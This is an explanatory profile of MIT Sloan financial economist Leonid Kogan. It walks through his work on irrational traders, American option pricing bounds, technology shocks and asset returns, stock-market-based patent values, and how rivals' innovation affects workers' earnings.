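# Leonid Kogan: from asset pricing to the effects of new technology on workers

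## Who is Leonid Kogan, and what did he work on first?

Leonid Kogan is a financial economist at the MIT Sloan School of Management. His field is asset pricing, the study of what determines the prices and average returns of shares, bonds and other assets. He matters to the debate on technology and jobs because he has applied the tools of asset pricing to it. With his former doctoral student Dimitris Papanikolaou and other co-authors, he has put dollar values on individual patents, which are legal rights to keep others from using an invention for a limited number of years. They have also traced what happens to workers' earnings when new technology arrives. Much of this later work concerns creative destruction, meaning growth in which new products and firms take business from existing ones.

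MIT Sloan's faculty page, *Leonid Kogan*, lists the effect of technological progress on labor income risk and inequality first among his recent projects. Others include the analysis of patents with large language models, the valuation of crypto assets and the pay of mutual fund managers. He started with mechanics, then moved to questions about traders and options.

### Education, posts and prizes

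Kogan earned a master's degree in mechanics and applied mathematics at Moscow State University in 1993, a doctorate in mechanics at Cornell in 1995 and a second doctorate, in finance, at MIT in 1999. According to his *Curriculum Vita*, which dates from about 2018, he then taught for two years at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, returned to MIT as an assistant professor in 2001 and got tenure in 2004. He has held the Nippon Telegraph and Telephone professorship since 2007. In 2007–08 he was also a senior researcher at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, where he wrote about correlated defaults and about commodity futures and inflation.

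He has been a member of the National Bureau of Economic Research, the main network of academic economists in the United States, since 2001. He was an editor of the *Review of Financial Studies*, one of the leading finance journals, from 2013 to 2015, and became chair of MIT's finance group in 2017. He now leads the faculty of the Master of Finance program. His courses have included finance theory, financial engineering and advanced financial economics, and by 2018 he had sat on 24 doctoral committees, including Papanikolaou's, which he chaired. The investment technology firm 55 Institutional Partners (2017), later known as 55ip, made him its chief investment scientist after he led the development of its tax software.

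Kogan has twice won first place in the American Finance Association's Dimensional Fund Advisors Prizes, which the *Journal of Finance* gives each year for the best papers outside corporate finance. The journal's associate editors choose the winners. He won in 2006 for a paper on irrational traders and in 2014, with Papanikolaou, for "Growth Opportunities, Technology Shocks, and Asset Prices". The asset manager PanAgora awarded him its Crowell Prize in 2007 for work with João Gomes and Motohiro Yogo on how the durability of what a firm sells is related to its stock returns, and a second-place Crowell Prize in 2013 for a paper on technological innovation and growth. His earliest award, a Lehman Brothers fellowship in 1998, was for research on how firms' difficulty in undoing investments affects asset prices.

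### Irrational traders

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that traders with wrong beliefs cannot affect prices for long, because they keep losing money to people who know better. Much of finance theory relies on some version of this argument, since its models assume that prices reflect the true odds.

The argument combines two claims that economists had usually treated as one: that irrational traders lose their wealth, and that traders without wealth have no effect on prices. Kogan, Ross, Jiang Wang and Mark Westerfield separated these claims in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2006) and found that the second does not follow from the first. They used a general equilibrium model, in which traders choose what to hold based on prices, and prices adjust until every asset has an owner, so each trader's choices affect everyone else's.

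Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2004), in a draft of the same paper, begin with an economy simple enough to solve by hand. It has one share, which pays a single dividend between 0 and 1 tomorrow. High dividends are more likely than low ones, and the average is two thirds. The economy also has a bond that pays exactly 1 whatever happens and serves as the unit of account, so its price is always 1. Everyone has logarithmic utility, so an extra dollar is worth twice as much to a person with half as much to spend.

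In equilibrium the share costs 0.50, so a buyer earns an average return of one third, while the bond's return is zero. The difference is a risk premium, the extra average return investors demand for holding an asset that does badly in bad times.

Now a second trader arrives, who owns very little. If the dividend falls below 0.01, which has a probability of one in ten thousand, this trader wants 99% of it. Otherwise the trader accepts a fixed amount just under 0.01. By the paper's formulas, this plan costs about 3% of the economy's wealth and halves the share price, from 0.50 to about 0.25. With a threshold of 0.001, the probability of the disaster falls to one in a million and the plan costs about 0.3% of the economy's wealth, but the share price is still about 0.25.

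When the dividend is tiny, everybody else is already nearly destitute, and the newcomer's claim leaves them with a hundredth of the little there is. Anything that pays out in that event therefore becomes extremely valuable to them today, and the bond does while the share hardly does. Nearly half of the bond's value now comes from its payment in the one-in-ten-thousand case. Because prices are measured in bonds, the whole change appears as a fall in the share price. More generally, with logarithmic utility, the effect of each dollar spent on a bet that pays only when total consumption equals *C* is proportional to 1/*C*, so bets on very bad times move prices the most per dollar.

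In the paper's main model, a trader behaves this way because he is too pessimistic. Two traders each start with half the economy. A single share will pay one dividend at a distant final date, and news about that dividend arrives continuously. One trader knows the dividend's true growth rate, while the other is wrong about it by a constant amount and never learns.

In one worked example, the true growth rate is 5% per period, the pessimist believes it is 0.5%, and the horizon is 400 periods, which can be read as years. After 150 periods, if good and bad luck have cancelled out, the pessimist owns about 0.1% of all wealth. The pessimist still affects prices, though by Friedman's reasoning that influence should have disappeared along with the wealth. The share's Sharpe ratio, its average extra return divided by its volatility, is about 0.45, compared with 0.15 without the pessimist. By the formulas,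 the share price is about a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. The pessimist can have this effect without borrowing heavily, because holding fewer shares than the other trader for a very long time already amounts to a bet on disaster.

Whether irrational traders lose their wealth depends on everyone's attitude to risk. With logarithmic utility they always do, because the rational trader holds the portfolio with the fastest expected growth, and any mistake means slower growth. Traders who are more averse to risk than that give up some growth for safety. A moderate optimist among them mistakenly buys more of the share, so the optimist's wealth grows faster than the rational trader's and eventually makes up nearly all the wealth in the market. Pessimists and extreme optimists still lose theirs. If γ measures risk aversion (logarithmic utility is γ = 1) and η measures optimism, the optimist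 survives as long as η does not exceed 2(γ − 1).

Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann had already argued in 1991 that optimists might survive in this way. They used a shortcut called partial equilibrium analysis, which assumes that a trader with little wealth does not affect prices. Kogan and colleagues tried the same shortcut in their own model and compared it with the full solution. For γ = 5, optimists survive up to η = 40 under the shortcut, but die out above η = 8 in the full solution. The error comes mostly from the assumed portfolios. An extreme optimist thinks it quite likely that the economy will boom and the lost wealth will return, and plans for it. In the paper's example, with η = 16, this trader initially invests about 17 times his or her wealth in the share, while the shortcut assumes about four times.

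These results are theoretical, and Kogan and his co-authors did not fit the model to market data. The size of the effects in their examples depends heavily on a horizon of centuries and a trader who ignores all evidence. People in the model also consume only at the final date. Alvaro Sandroni had found, as had Lawrence Blume and David Easley, that traders with wrong beliefs do die out when people consume along the way and total output stays between fixed bounds. Kogan and his co-authors reply that survival remains possible without such bounds, but they leave the full analysis for later work. The distinction between survival and influence seems the sturdier result, since the economy they solved by hand is enough to establish it. When the four returned to the subject, they found that survival depends on how traders' forecast errors compare with their attitudes to risk. The effect on prices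 depends on how much traders' shares of consumption fluctuate, and the level of those shares is not enough to determine it.

### American options

His other early line of work is closer to engineering. An option is a right to buy or sell an asset at a price fixed in advance. The holder of a European option can exercise it only on its last day, while the holder of an American option can exercise it on any day up to then. Valuing an American option therefore requires knowing the best rule for when to exercise it. With one underlying asset, a computer can find the rule by working backwards from the last day. With many assets, the number of possible situations grows too fast for this method, so practitioners use approximations without knowing how far off they are.

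In *Pricing American Options* (2004), Martin Haugh and Kogan gave a way to measure the error in any approximate price by using it to compute a lower and an upper bound on the true price. They also proved that the bounds are close together when the approximation is good.

The lower bound is the easier one to find. The holder can follow any exercise rule, so the average payoff from a given rule over many simulated price paths cannot exceed the option's value under the best rule.

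For the upper bound one imagines a holder who can see the future. Such a person always exercises at the best moment, so the average payoff is at least the true value, and usually well above it. The remedy is to charge for the foresight. One makes the holder take a series of side bets that are fair, in that they cost an ordinary holder nothing on average, but that lose money in just those cases where foresight pays. In one common form the result reads

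value = min over *M* of E[ max over *t* of (*h*ₜ − *M*ₜ) ],

where *h*ₜ is the payoff from exercising at date *t*, *M*ₜ is the running loss on a series of fair bets that starts at zero, and E is the average over price paths, weighted by the probabilities used for pricing. Mathematicians call this a dual problem: a search for the best exercise rule, which approaches the value from below, has become a search for the best set of charges, which approaches it from above.

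A small example shows how the two bounds get closer together. An option lets its holder sell an asset at the end of either of two months. In each month the asset's price goes up or down with equal probability, and all payoffs are in today's money.

| Price moves | Exercise after month 1 | Exercise after month 2 | Best with foresight | Best with foresight and side bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
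| up, down | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| down, up | 12 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| down, down | 12 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| **Average** | **6** | **6** | **8** | **7** |

Suppose the approximate rule is always to wait until the end, which earns 6 on average, while someone with perfect foresight would earn 8. The true value is then at least 6 (the lower bound) and at most 8 (the upper bound).

Foresight helps only after a first fall, when the holder knows whether to take 12 now or wait for 16. Suppose anyone who waits at that point must also make a side bet that loses 4 if the price falls again and wins 4 if it rises. Waiting for the 16 then yields only 12, no better than exercising at once, and the upper bound drops to 7. A bet of 2 would lower it only to 7.5. Exercising after a first fall and otherwise waiting is a better rule, and it raises the lower bound to 7 as well. Since the bounds are equal, the option is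 worth 7.

In a real problem, no table lists the right bets, so Haugh and Kogan derive them from the approximate price and then estimate the two bounds by simulation. If the bounds are far apart, either the exercise rule or the charges need more work.

L. C. G. Rogers had independently proposed a similar dual method in 2002. Haugh and Kogan, with Jiang Wang, later applied the idea to portfolio choice, where it gives an upper bound on how much an investor could improve on a given strategy. *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, which credits Haugh and Kogan as its inspiration, extends the approach beyond finance to sequential decisions in general. In one of its examples, a firm must decide how much stock to order each period. The firm can use the bounds to judge whether a simple ordering rule is good enough or whether a rule that looks further ahead is worth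 the extra effort.

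## Why did an asset-pricing economist begin to study new technology?

Besides irrational traders and options, Kogan's early work examined how a firm's investment in factories and equipment affects its share price. This led him to technology, because shareholders are partly buying the firm's chance to build profitable projects later, and new technology changes what that chance is worth.

### Investments that firms cannot undo

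In "An Equilibrium Model of Irreversible Investment" (2001), Kogan assumed that a firm can build a factory but cannot turn it back into cash. Suppose a factory costs $100 million to build. If good news lifts the market value of existing factories above that, firms build more, and the extra supply pushes the value back down. After bad news, the value can fall to $70 million and stay there because firms cannot undo their investment. Share prices therefore swing more when firms have stopped investing than when they are building, so a share's risk changes over time.

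In 2003 João Gomes, Kogan and Lu Zhang used a model with many firms to study why some shares earn more than others. In the standard theory, the capital asset pricing model, shares differ in expected return only because they differ in beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the market. The best-known exception is the value premium. "Value" shares, which are cheap relative to the firm's accounting value, have earned more on average than expensive "growth" shares. In *Growth Opportunities, Technology Shocks, and Asset Prices* (2014), Kogan and Papanikolaou put the gap between the cheapest and most expensive tenths of shares at 5.4 percentage points a year, even though the two groups had almost the same beta.

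The 2003 model could not easily explain this. It had only one economy-wide technology shock, which affected old and new capital alike, and with one such shock, average returns stay close to what betas predict. Growth shares also rise and fall together, even across industries, for reasons largely unrelated to the market. Both facts suggested a second economy-wide shock that affects growth firms more than others.

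### Cheaper machines

Papanikolaou, who finished at MIT in 2007 and is now a finance professor at Northwestern University, was already studying one candidate, the investment-specific technology shock. This is an improvement that makes new capital goods better or cheaper but leaves existing ones unchanged, so a firm gets none of the benefit until it buys the new goods. Computers are the classic example. Kogan and Papanikolaou (2012), in a working-paper version of their article, note that a typical server cost $5,000 in 2011, while a leading machine of 1960 cost $5.1 million in 2011 dollars. The computing power of the 2011 server would have cost about $160 million in 1960.

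RePEc's *Dimitris Papanikolaou*, an online list of his publications, includes a 2008 conference paper on these shocks and a first joint paper with Kogan from 2009. The joint work became *Growth Opportunities and Technology Shocks* (2010), a five-page article on how to measure the part of a firm's value that comes from projects it has not yet started. *Firm Characteristics and Stock Returns* (2013) traced several other known return patterns, such as those linked to profitability and past investment, to the same kind of shock. The 2014 article has the fullest account of the mechanism.

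It divides a firm's value *V* into two parts:

*V* = *xA* + *xz*ᵏ*G*, with *k* = α/(1 − α).

*A* stands for the firm's existing projects and *G* for those it may start later. *x* is the productivity of all capital. *z* rises when new capital goods get cheaper, and it appears only in the second part. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely a project's output grows in proportion to the capital the firm puts into it. Kogan and Papanikolaou set α at 0.85, which makes *k* about 5.7. A 1% rise in *z* then raises the value of growth opportunities by about 5.8%, because the firm pays less for each machine and builds bigger projects.

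Take two firms worth $100 million each, one mostly factories and the other mostly plans.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Existing assets | $80 million | $40 million |
| Growth opportunities | $20 million | $60 million |
| Total value after a 1% rise in *z* | $101.2 million | $103.5 million |
| Average yearly return above the risk-free rate | 8.2% | 4.7% |

The last row comes from the model's formula for average returns. With the values in the article's parameter table, each firm earns 10.0% for its exposure to *x*, minus 8.9% times the share of its value that comes from growth opportunities. (The slightly different values in the article's text would narrow the gap between the two firms from about three and a half percentage points to a little under three.) Firm B earns less because its shares do well when capital goods get cheaper and, by the model's assumptions, investors especially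 want money at such times.

Kogan and Papanikolaou made that assumption without deriving it, and they chose the size of the deduction so that the model would roughly match the average return on value shares relative to growth shares. The model's success with the value premium is therefore partly built in, and other evidence matters more for judging the model.

### Measuring exposure to the shock

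A firm's accounts don't show its growth opportunities, and data on equipment prices are too infrequent to track a firm's changing exposure. Kogan and Papanikolaou used share prices instead. Makers of capital goods gain from a positive shock because they sell so much more that their profits rise despite the lower price. The return on their shares minus the return on the shares of firms that make consumption goods therefore gives a weekly measure of the shock. The two economists estimated, for each year, how strongly each consumption-goods firm's weekly return moved with this difference. They then sorted the firms into ten groups by exposure, using American data from 1964 to 2008 and leaving out banks and utilities.

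The most exposed firms look like firms with many plans. They spent 6.0% of sales on research and development, against 1.4% in the least exposed group, and they invested more and paid out less. Their investment also reacted more to the shock. When capital-goods makers had a year one standard deviation better than average, investment rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the most exposed fifth of firms and by 0.05 in the least exposed fifth. This result supports the mechanism without relying on the assumption about what investors want.

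The next table compares average yearly returns in the data with those in the calibrated model, whose parameters are set to match the economy.

| | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed tenth minus least exposed tenth | −2.2% | −3.6% |
| The same, after allowing for beta | −6.2% | −5.7% |
| Value tenth minus growth tenth | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| The same, after allowing for beta | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| Capital-goods makers minus consumption-goods makers | −1.4% | −3.9% |

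In the second row, the most exposed shares had higher betas, so by the standard theory they should have earned more, but they earned less. The model fits the data worst in the last row, where the actual gap is much smaller than the predicted one.

### Objections to the investment-shock explanation

Jonathan Lewellen, Stefan Nagel and Jay Shanken (2010) and Kent Daniel and Sheridan Titman (2012) warned that value shares move together so strongly that almost any variable correlated with this common movement can seem to explain their returns. They recommended testing such theories on industries as well. Kogan and Papanikolaou did so with 30 industries and estimated a price of risk (the reward per unit of exposure) between −0.52 and −0.70, which is still negative but somewhat smaller in size than the −0.68 to −0.91 they estimated for the ten exposure groups.

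Some of their other checks went less well. When they fixed the capital-goods portfolio's reward at what it had actually earned, adding the portfolio to the standard theory reduced the squared pricing errors for value and growth shares only from 0.65% to 0.43%. A common statistical test rejected every version of the model on those shares, although it also rejects the model in 10 to 17% of simulations in which the model is true. Shares in all ten exposure groups tended to fall when equipment got cheaper, whereas in the model they rise. Kogan and Papanikolaou suggest that a fuller model would account for this fall, because better machines can reduce the value of old ones. They also suggest that their theory concerns the differences between groups.

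The most serious objection is that cheaper machines are good for the economy, so it is odd to assume that investors would accept lower returns for protection against them. Papanikolaou answered in a 2011 article that households consume less at first in order to invest, so money is scarce just when machines get cheap. In *Left Behind*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and Noah Stoffman (2018) call the evidence for that initial fall in consumption mixed. They also concede, citing work by Nagel, Serhiy Kozak and Shrihari Santosh, that a model which takes investors' valuations as given cannot rule out sentiment as the source of the return differences. A better answer would have to derive those valuations from people's circumstances, which requires working out who gains from new technology and who loses.

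### Displacement risk

Kogan had been working on such an answer since 2008 with Nicolae Gârleanu, then at Berkeley, and Stavros Panageas, then at Chicago. They called their first draft *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* and published it as *Displacement risk and asset returns* (2012). In their model, new generations keep arriving, and some newcomers bring new products and start new firms.

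Suppose the people already in an economy produce 100 and consume all of it. Innovation then raises output to 110, of which newcomers take 15. Total consumption rises by 10%, but the original group's consumption falls by 5%. This is an example of displacement risk, the risk that innovation moves income from existing firms and workers to newcomers even as total output rises. Existing firms lose income because customers switch to new products, and older workers do because their skills fit the old products, as happened to skilled artisans when factories replaced their workshops.

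The losers would like to insure themselves through a contract with the future winners, who would promise part of their gains in return for help if innovation turns out to be slow. But many of those winners are still children or not yet born, so they cannot sign such a contract, and the risk stays with those already in the market.

Some existing firms own plans for future products and gain when innovation speeds up, so their shares give investors partial protection. Investors bid up the price of these growth shares and accept a lower average return on them. Existing firms as a whole lose profits to newcomers, so investors demand a high average return for holding the market. The model connects the value premium with another old puzzle, the large gap between the average returns on shares and on safe assets.

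To judge the size of the risk, Gârleanu and colleagues compared the consumption of households from different generations. If innovation permanently moves income to newcomers, a generation that starts work during a wave of innovation should consume more than older generations for the rest of its life. The differences they found supported the model. Consumption reflects people's lives more directly than share prices do, but generations also differ in education, family size and much else, and a generation's average does not show which of its members lost.

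### Why shareholders miss part of the gains

In the displacement model, everyone born at the same time consumes the same amount. In reality, most inequality is within generations, and so was most of the rise in American income inequality between 1978 and 2012. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman therefore built a model in which people of the same age can end up very unequal. They circulated the paper from 2013 as *Winners and Losers* and published it in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020 as *Left Behind*.

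In the model, people who own shares in innovative firms get only part of the gains from innovation, because a firm has to buy its ideas from the people who have them. If an idea is worth $10 million after all other costs and its inventor can bargain for 60%, the shareholders get $4 million. They also own the old factories that the new project makes less valuable. "Inventor" here includes founders, early employees, venture capitalists and executives as well as engineers. Firms cannot easily avoid paying these people, since they can leave and take their ideas with them. In one survey that Kogan and colleagues cite, 71% of the founders of fast-growing American firms had copied or adapted an idea from an earlier job.

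Households also cannot sell a stake in their future ideas to protect themselves in case others have valuable ideas first. Each household's share of total wealth therefore shrinks a little all the time, as payments go to inventors, and jumps on the rare occasions when the household itself innovates.

For example, let one household in a hundred innovate each year, and let payments for ideas equal 1% of all wealth. Ninety-nine households then lose 1% of their share of wealth, and the remaining one roughly doubles its share. If new technology makes ideas twice as valuable, the ninety-nine lose 2% and the winner's share roughly triples. The average change is zero in both cases, but the typical household is worse off relative to the rest, and the gamble has become larger. (An erratum of 2020 corrects a different part of the wealth equation, the income from annuities, and leaves this part unchanged.)

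Households in the model dislike the larger gamble because they are averse to risk and because they care about how much they consume relative to others, so they mind falling behind even when their own consumption grows. When technology improves all capital, the rise in total consumption outweighs these losses. When the improvement comes only with new equipment, payments to inventors rise much more, and the losses outweigh the gain. Investors then want protection against this second kind of progress, and growth shares offer it. The model therefore derives the minus sign that the 2014 article assumed.

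Kogan and colleagues estimated the model by choosing parameters that make simulated data resemble American data. The model reproduces a high average return on shares, volatile share prices, a low and stable interest rate and the value premium, while keeping total consumption fairly smooth. It also produces realistic inequality of income and wealth, especially at the top. The fit depends on the assumptions that some progress comes only with new equipment, that people cannot sell claims on future ideas, and that they care about relative consumption. If any one of these is dropped, the model matches the data less well, especially the gap between value and growth shares. The last assumption seems the most open to dispute, though the article cites surveys in which people report being less happy when their neighbors earn more.

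For a more direct check, the three economists estimated the value of new ideas from patents and share prices. In years when this value rose, growth shares did better than value shares, the market as a whole did worse, and inequality in consumption, income and wealth increased. The model predicted this whole pattern. But these are correlations in national data, so something else could have caused both the inventions and the inequality.

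None of this work follows an individual worker whose income falls. Kogan and his co-authors fitted their models to share prices, investment, consumption and other broad measures, and inferred the losses from them. In *Left Behind*, wages rise in the years after better equipment arrives, and old firms lose profits partly because labor costs more. All households supply the same labor, so no one has a skill that can become obsolete. The displacement model does include such skills, but its evidence comes from the consumption of whole generations. Kogan and Papanikolaou needed earnings records to find out which workers lose and how much, and they obtained them from the Social Security Administration for their next project, *Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk*, with Lawrence Schmidt and Jae Song.

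## What do share prices show about an invention's effect on firms and workers?

Earnings records show when a worker's pay falls, but economists also need to know which inventions matter before they can link the fall to new technology. Patent counts are a poor guide because patents differ enormously in value. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017) instead valued patents by the movement of the owner's share price. Kogan later used these values to measure innovation in his research on workers.

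### From a share price to a patent value

The United States patent office issues patents on Tuesdays and publishes the list the same day. Kogan, Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Noah Stoffman matched 1.8 million patents from 1926 to 2010 to listed firms. For each patent, they took the owner's share return from the Tuesday it was issued to that Thursday and subtracted the market's return.

Some patents visibly move a company's share price. In November 2001, Amazon received a patent on using electronic shopping carts to generate recommendations, and its shares rose 34% in two days, adding $900 million to its market value. Usually, though, other news affects the price much more than the patent does. Squared returns are only about 1.5% larger in the days after a grant than at other times, so the four economists attribute only that fraction of the variation in returns to patents.

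They assume that a patent never lowers its owner's share price, and that the effect of other news follows a bell curve centered on zero. If *R* is the three-day return, the best estimate of the patent's part of it is

E[*v* | *R*] = δ*R* + √δ · σ · φ(*x*)/Φ(*x*), with *x* = √δ · *R*/σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the return from other news, δ = 0.0145 is the patent's part of the total variation, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The dollar value follows from

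patent value = 1/(1 − 0.56) × 1/*N* × E[*v* | *R*] × *M*,

where *M* is the firm's market value on the day before the grant and *N* is the number of patents it received that day. The first factor, about 2.27, corrects for what investors already expected. About 56% of applications succeeded in the 1990s, so the share price should already include 56% of the patent's value, and the grant adds only the other 44%.

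Take a firm worth $1 billion that receives two patents on the same day, with σ at 4%.

| Three-day return minus the market's | Part due to the patents | Value of each patent |
|---|---|---|
| +4% | 0.41% | $4.6 million |
| 0% | 0.38% | $4.4 million |
| −4% | 0.36% | $4.1 million |

The method gives patents a positive value even if the share price falls, because it attributes the fall to other news. The size of the price reaction matters little, and the best and worst cases in the table differ by only about a tenth. If σ were 10%, the formula would attribute only about 1.2 percentage points of Amazon's 34% jump to the patent. The firm's size matters far more. With the same returns, a firm ten times as large would have patents worth ten times as much.

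The median value of the 1.8 million patents is $3.2 million and the average is $10.4 million, in 1982 dollars. The top 1% are each worth more than $121 million.

### Citations, firms and their rivals

New patents cite the earlier ones they build on, so a patent with many later citations was probably a scientific advance. Kogan and colleagues found that one more citation for a typical patent is associated with a 3.2% higher value among patents of the same year and technology, but only a 0.1% higher value among patents that the same firm received in the same year. Even this weak link seems real, because it vanished when they repeated the exercise 500 times with random grant dates within the year. But the firm, its size, the year and the type of technology together account for about 95% of the variation in the logarithm of patent values. The method is therefore much better for telling innovative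 firms apart than for ranking one firm's patents.

The patent values predict changes in firms' profits and employment. The four economists added up the value of each firm's patents each year and divided the total by the firm's assets. After this measure rose by one standard deviation, a firm's profits were 4.6% higher five years later and its workforce was 2.5% larger. After the measure rose by the same amount among the other firms in its industry, its profits were 3.8% lower and its workforce was 2.7% smaller. When the economists measured innovation by citations instead, they found no similar loss from rivals' innovation. This makes sense if citations reflect a patent's scientific importance, while share prices reflect the profits it brings its owner, including profits taken from other firms.

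Across the economy, a rise of one standard deviation in total patent value was associated with 1.6 to 6.5% more output over five years, depending on the method, so innovating firms' gains do not come only at the expense of rivals.

### Doubts about the patent values

The patent values may be too high overall. Kogan and his co-authors cite a survey of inventors in which about 68% of European patents had a minimum selling price below €1 million. A different assumption about the typical patent would lower their median estimate from $3.2 million to $1.8 million. They reply that differences between patents can be meaningful even if the average is too high.

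Another difficulty is that the patent office kept applications secret until late 2000, so investors could also learn from a grant how good the invention was. The economists compared patents filed just before and just after the rule changed and found no significant difference in how much share prices moved. They also had no good way to let the chance of approval vary with a patent's value.

The method also measures only what a patent is worth to its owner. A minor invention that keeps competitors out can be worth more to a firm than a major advance that everyone copies. The economists could match only 31% of American patents to firms with share prices, so the data leave out most start-ups, which are an important source of creative destruction.

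Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation*, found that the error in the estimates is negatively correlated with a patent's true value, so the method tends to undervalue the best patents relative to the worst. As the example above shows, this happens because the formula pulls every estimate toward what is typical for a firm of that size and volatility. In an earlier version of the paper, *Revisiting the Private Value of Scientific Inventions*, they advised against using the values in their current form to compare the averages of different groups of patents. They called such comparisons "internally inconsistent" because the formula assumes that all of a firm's patents in a given year come from the same distribution.

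The Chicago Fed's *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2026) applied the method to patents from 1986 to 2019 and valued the average AI patent at $71.5 million in 2024 dollars, compared with $51.3 million for software patents and $34.7 million for patents unrelated to AI. Some of this gap could reflect the size of the firms that patent AI. The paper also found that firms with more valuable AI patents grew faster over the next five years, in both employment and revenue. Its estimates for whole sectors were too imprecise to tell whether there was an effect. All these patents predate the spread of generative AI.

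### Following the workers

Kogan and Papanikolaou first combined patent values with individual earnings in their 2020 paper with Schmidt and Song. Kogan and colleagues found that innovation by competing firms goes with lower earnings and a greater risk of large losses. Brice Green of MIT then joined Kogan, Papanikolaou and Schmidt to write a replacement, *Winners and Losers: Competition, Creative Destruction, and Labor Income Risk*, which Kogan and colleagues issued as a working paper in July 2026. (It is a different paper from the early draft of *Left Behind* with the same main title.)

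In their February 2026 draft, Kogan and colleagues take people from the Current Population Survey, a large household survey, and use Social Security records to find what each employer paid them between 1980 and 2020. They use employer numbers to link these people to listed firms. The sample has 780,000 people aged 25 to 55 and 5.6 million person-years (one person observed in one year). People enter the sample while they work for a listed firm, but their later earnings count whoever employs them.

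The main measure compares a worker's average yearly earnings in the five years after an innovation with the average over the three years up to it, adjusting for how pay usually changes with age. Someone who averaged $60,000 before and $54,000 afterwards has lost about 10%. Six months without work would lower the five-year average as much as a 10% pay cut lasting all five years.

The records do not show why people leave their jobs. The four economists therefore count a departure as job destruction if the worker's five-year earnings growth is also in the lowest fifth. This measure misses people who are laid off and soon find an equally good job. It also includes some who leave by choice, for example to work fewer hours or to become self-employed, since the wage records leave out self-employment income.

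They then compared workers of similar age and past earnings whose employers or employers' rivals innovated to different degrees. The table gives the five-year effects of a one-standard-deviation rise in innovation.

| | Own firm innovates | Rivals innovate |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's profits | +5.6% | −4.1% |
| Firm's workforce | +2.9% | −2.7% |
| Firm's total payroll | +4.9% | −3.4% |
| Earnings of incumbent workers | +0.8 points | −1.2 points |
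| Earnings of incumbents in the top 5% | +2.6 points | −4.0 points |
| Probability of job destruction | −0.33 points | +0.81 points |
| The same for the top 5% | −0.79 points | +1.87 points |

Incumbent workers are those already at the firm when an innovation arrives. The pass-through is the percentage change in their earnings for each 1% change in the firm's profits. It is about 0.14 when the firm's own inventions raise profits and 0.29 when rivals' inventions lower them, so a 10% fall in profits lowers incumbents' earnings by about 2.9%. For the top 5% of earners, the two figures are 0.45 and 0.95. The losses also last longer. After ten years the average gain has shrunk to 0.6 points, while the loss is still 1.2 points.

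The exact size of the gap between gains and losses is uncertain. In a closely related regression, earnings fall by 1.2 points (standard error 0.4) and profits fall by 4.2% (standard error 1.2). The ratio of the two could therefore be well above or below 0.29.

A few workers also lose much more than these averages. When rivals innovate, the median worker's earnings growth falls by 0.8 points, but the 5th percentile, which marks off the worst outcomes, falls by 2.2. For the top earners, the median falls by about 2 points and the 5th percentile by about 7.1. This concentration of losses matters to people who dislike risk. A 1% chance of losing half one's earnings is an average loss of 0.5%, but a person as risk-averse as the workers in the paper's model would give up about 2.2% of earnings for certain to avoid it.

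### Is innovation the cause?

Rivals' innovation could coincide with something else that hurts workers, such as a fall in demand for the industry's products. Kogan and his co-authors found no unusual trend in firms' profits, pay or employment in the five years before an innovation. Workers' earnings growth also did not predict innovation six to ten years later. Once they accounted for the profits of a worker's own firm, rivals' profits had no meaningful effect on that worker's earnings, as one would expect if the harm comes from the firm losing business.

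Because the formula for patent values multiplies by market value, a stock-market boom in an industry raises its measured innovation even if its inventions are no better than before, and a slump may follow. The economists got similar results when they divided patent values by a measure of firm size that includes market value, which should remove much of this effect. The results also held when they identified rivals by the similarity of their products, and when they used tax returns, which include income from stock options.

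The effects are concentrated in industries that innovate a lot, where rivals' innovation lowers the earnings of the top 5% by 4.3 points, compared with 0.4 points in other industries. These tests make a common cause less likely but cannot rule it out, because the inventions were not assigned at random.

### Why losses reach workers more than gains

*Winners and Losers* starts from a simple model in which employers have some power over wages because workers cannot easily find an equally good job elsewhere. If a 1% higher wage attracts *e*% more workers, then

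pass-through = 1/(1 + *e*).

With *e* = 6, the pass-through is 0.14. People whose skills are worth much less elsewhere are slower to move, so their *e* is lower and their pay follows profits more closely. This helps explain why high earners are more exposed, but the formula gives the same pass-through for gains and losses.

The difference comes from hiring and job loss. A firm that takes a product line from a competitor hires more people, so part of the extra payroll goes to new workers. When a firm loses a product line, all the job losses fall on existing workers.

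In the full model, each worker can choose among five jobs and is better suited to some than to others. Suppose one person could earn $200,000 in the best job and $120,000 in the next best. If a rival takes over the product line behind the best job, this person probably loses $80,000 a year. The model replaces the lost job with a new one chosen at random, but the new one is unlikely to be as good. Someone whose five jobs all pay about $40,000 loses little and has a fair chance of getting a better one.

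In the 2020 paper, Kogan and colleagues had a different explanation for why workers gain so little from their own firm's inventions. They assumed that a firm's new technology might no longer suit its skilled workers. In the newer model, workers benefit when the product they work on improves, and the risk to their skills comes from competitors.

To test the new explanation, the economists compared patents that resemble the firm's own recent ones with those that do not. Unfamiliar inventions more often take a firm into new products, so incumbent workers should receive less of the gains. These inventions raised profits by 9.3%, against 3.9% for familiar ones, but their pass-through was lower, at 0.12 against 0.17. For the top 5% of earners, pass-through was 0.25 against 0.73. These differences fit the explanation, but the standard errors are large, and for workers as a whole the difference could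 easily be chance. The rise in job destruction after rivals innovate is stronger evidence for the explanation.

### What the model implies for subsidies

Economists usually favor subsidies for innovation because other firms can build on each invention. In *Winners and Losers*, the benefit to workers depends on what kind of innovation the subsidy encourages. Kogan and his co-authors considered subsidies that raise economic growth by one percentage point for a single year, and calculated what share of the next 20 years' earnings workers would give up in exchange for them. If workers could insure fully against losing their jobs, they would give up 1%.

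| What the subsidy encourages | Average willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| All innovation | 0.86% |
| Firms improving their own products | 0.96% |
| Firms and newcomers taking over rivals' products | −1.43% |

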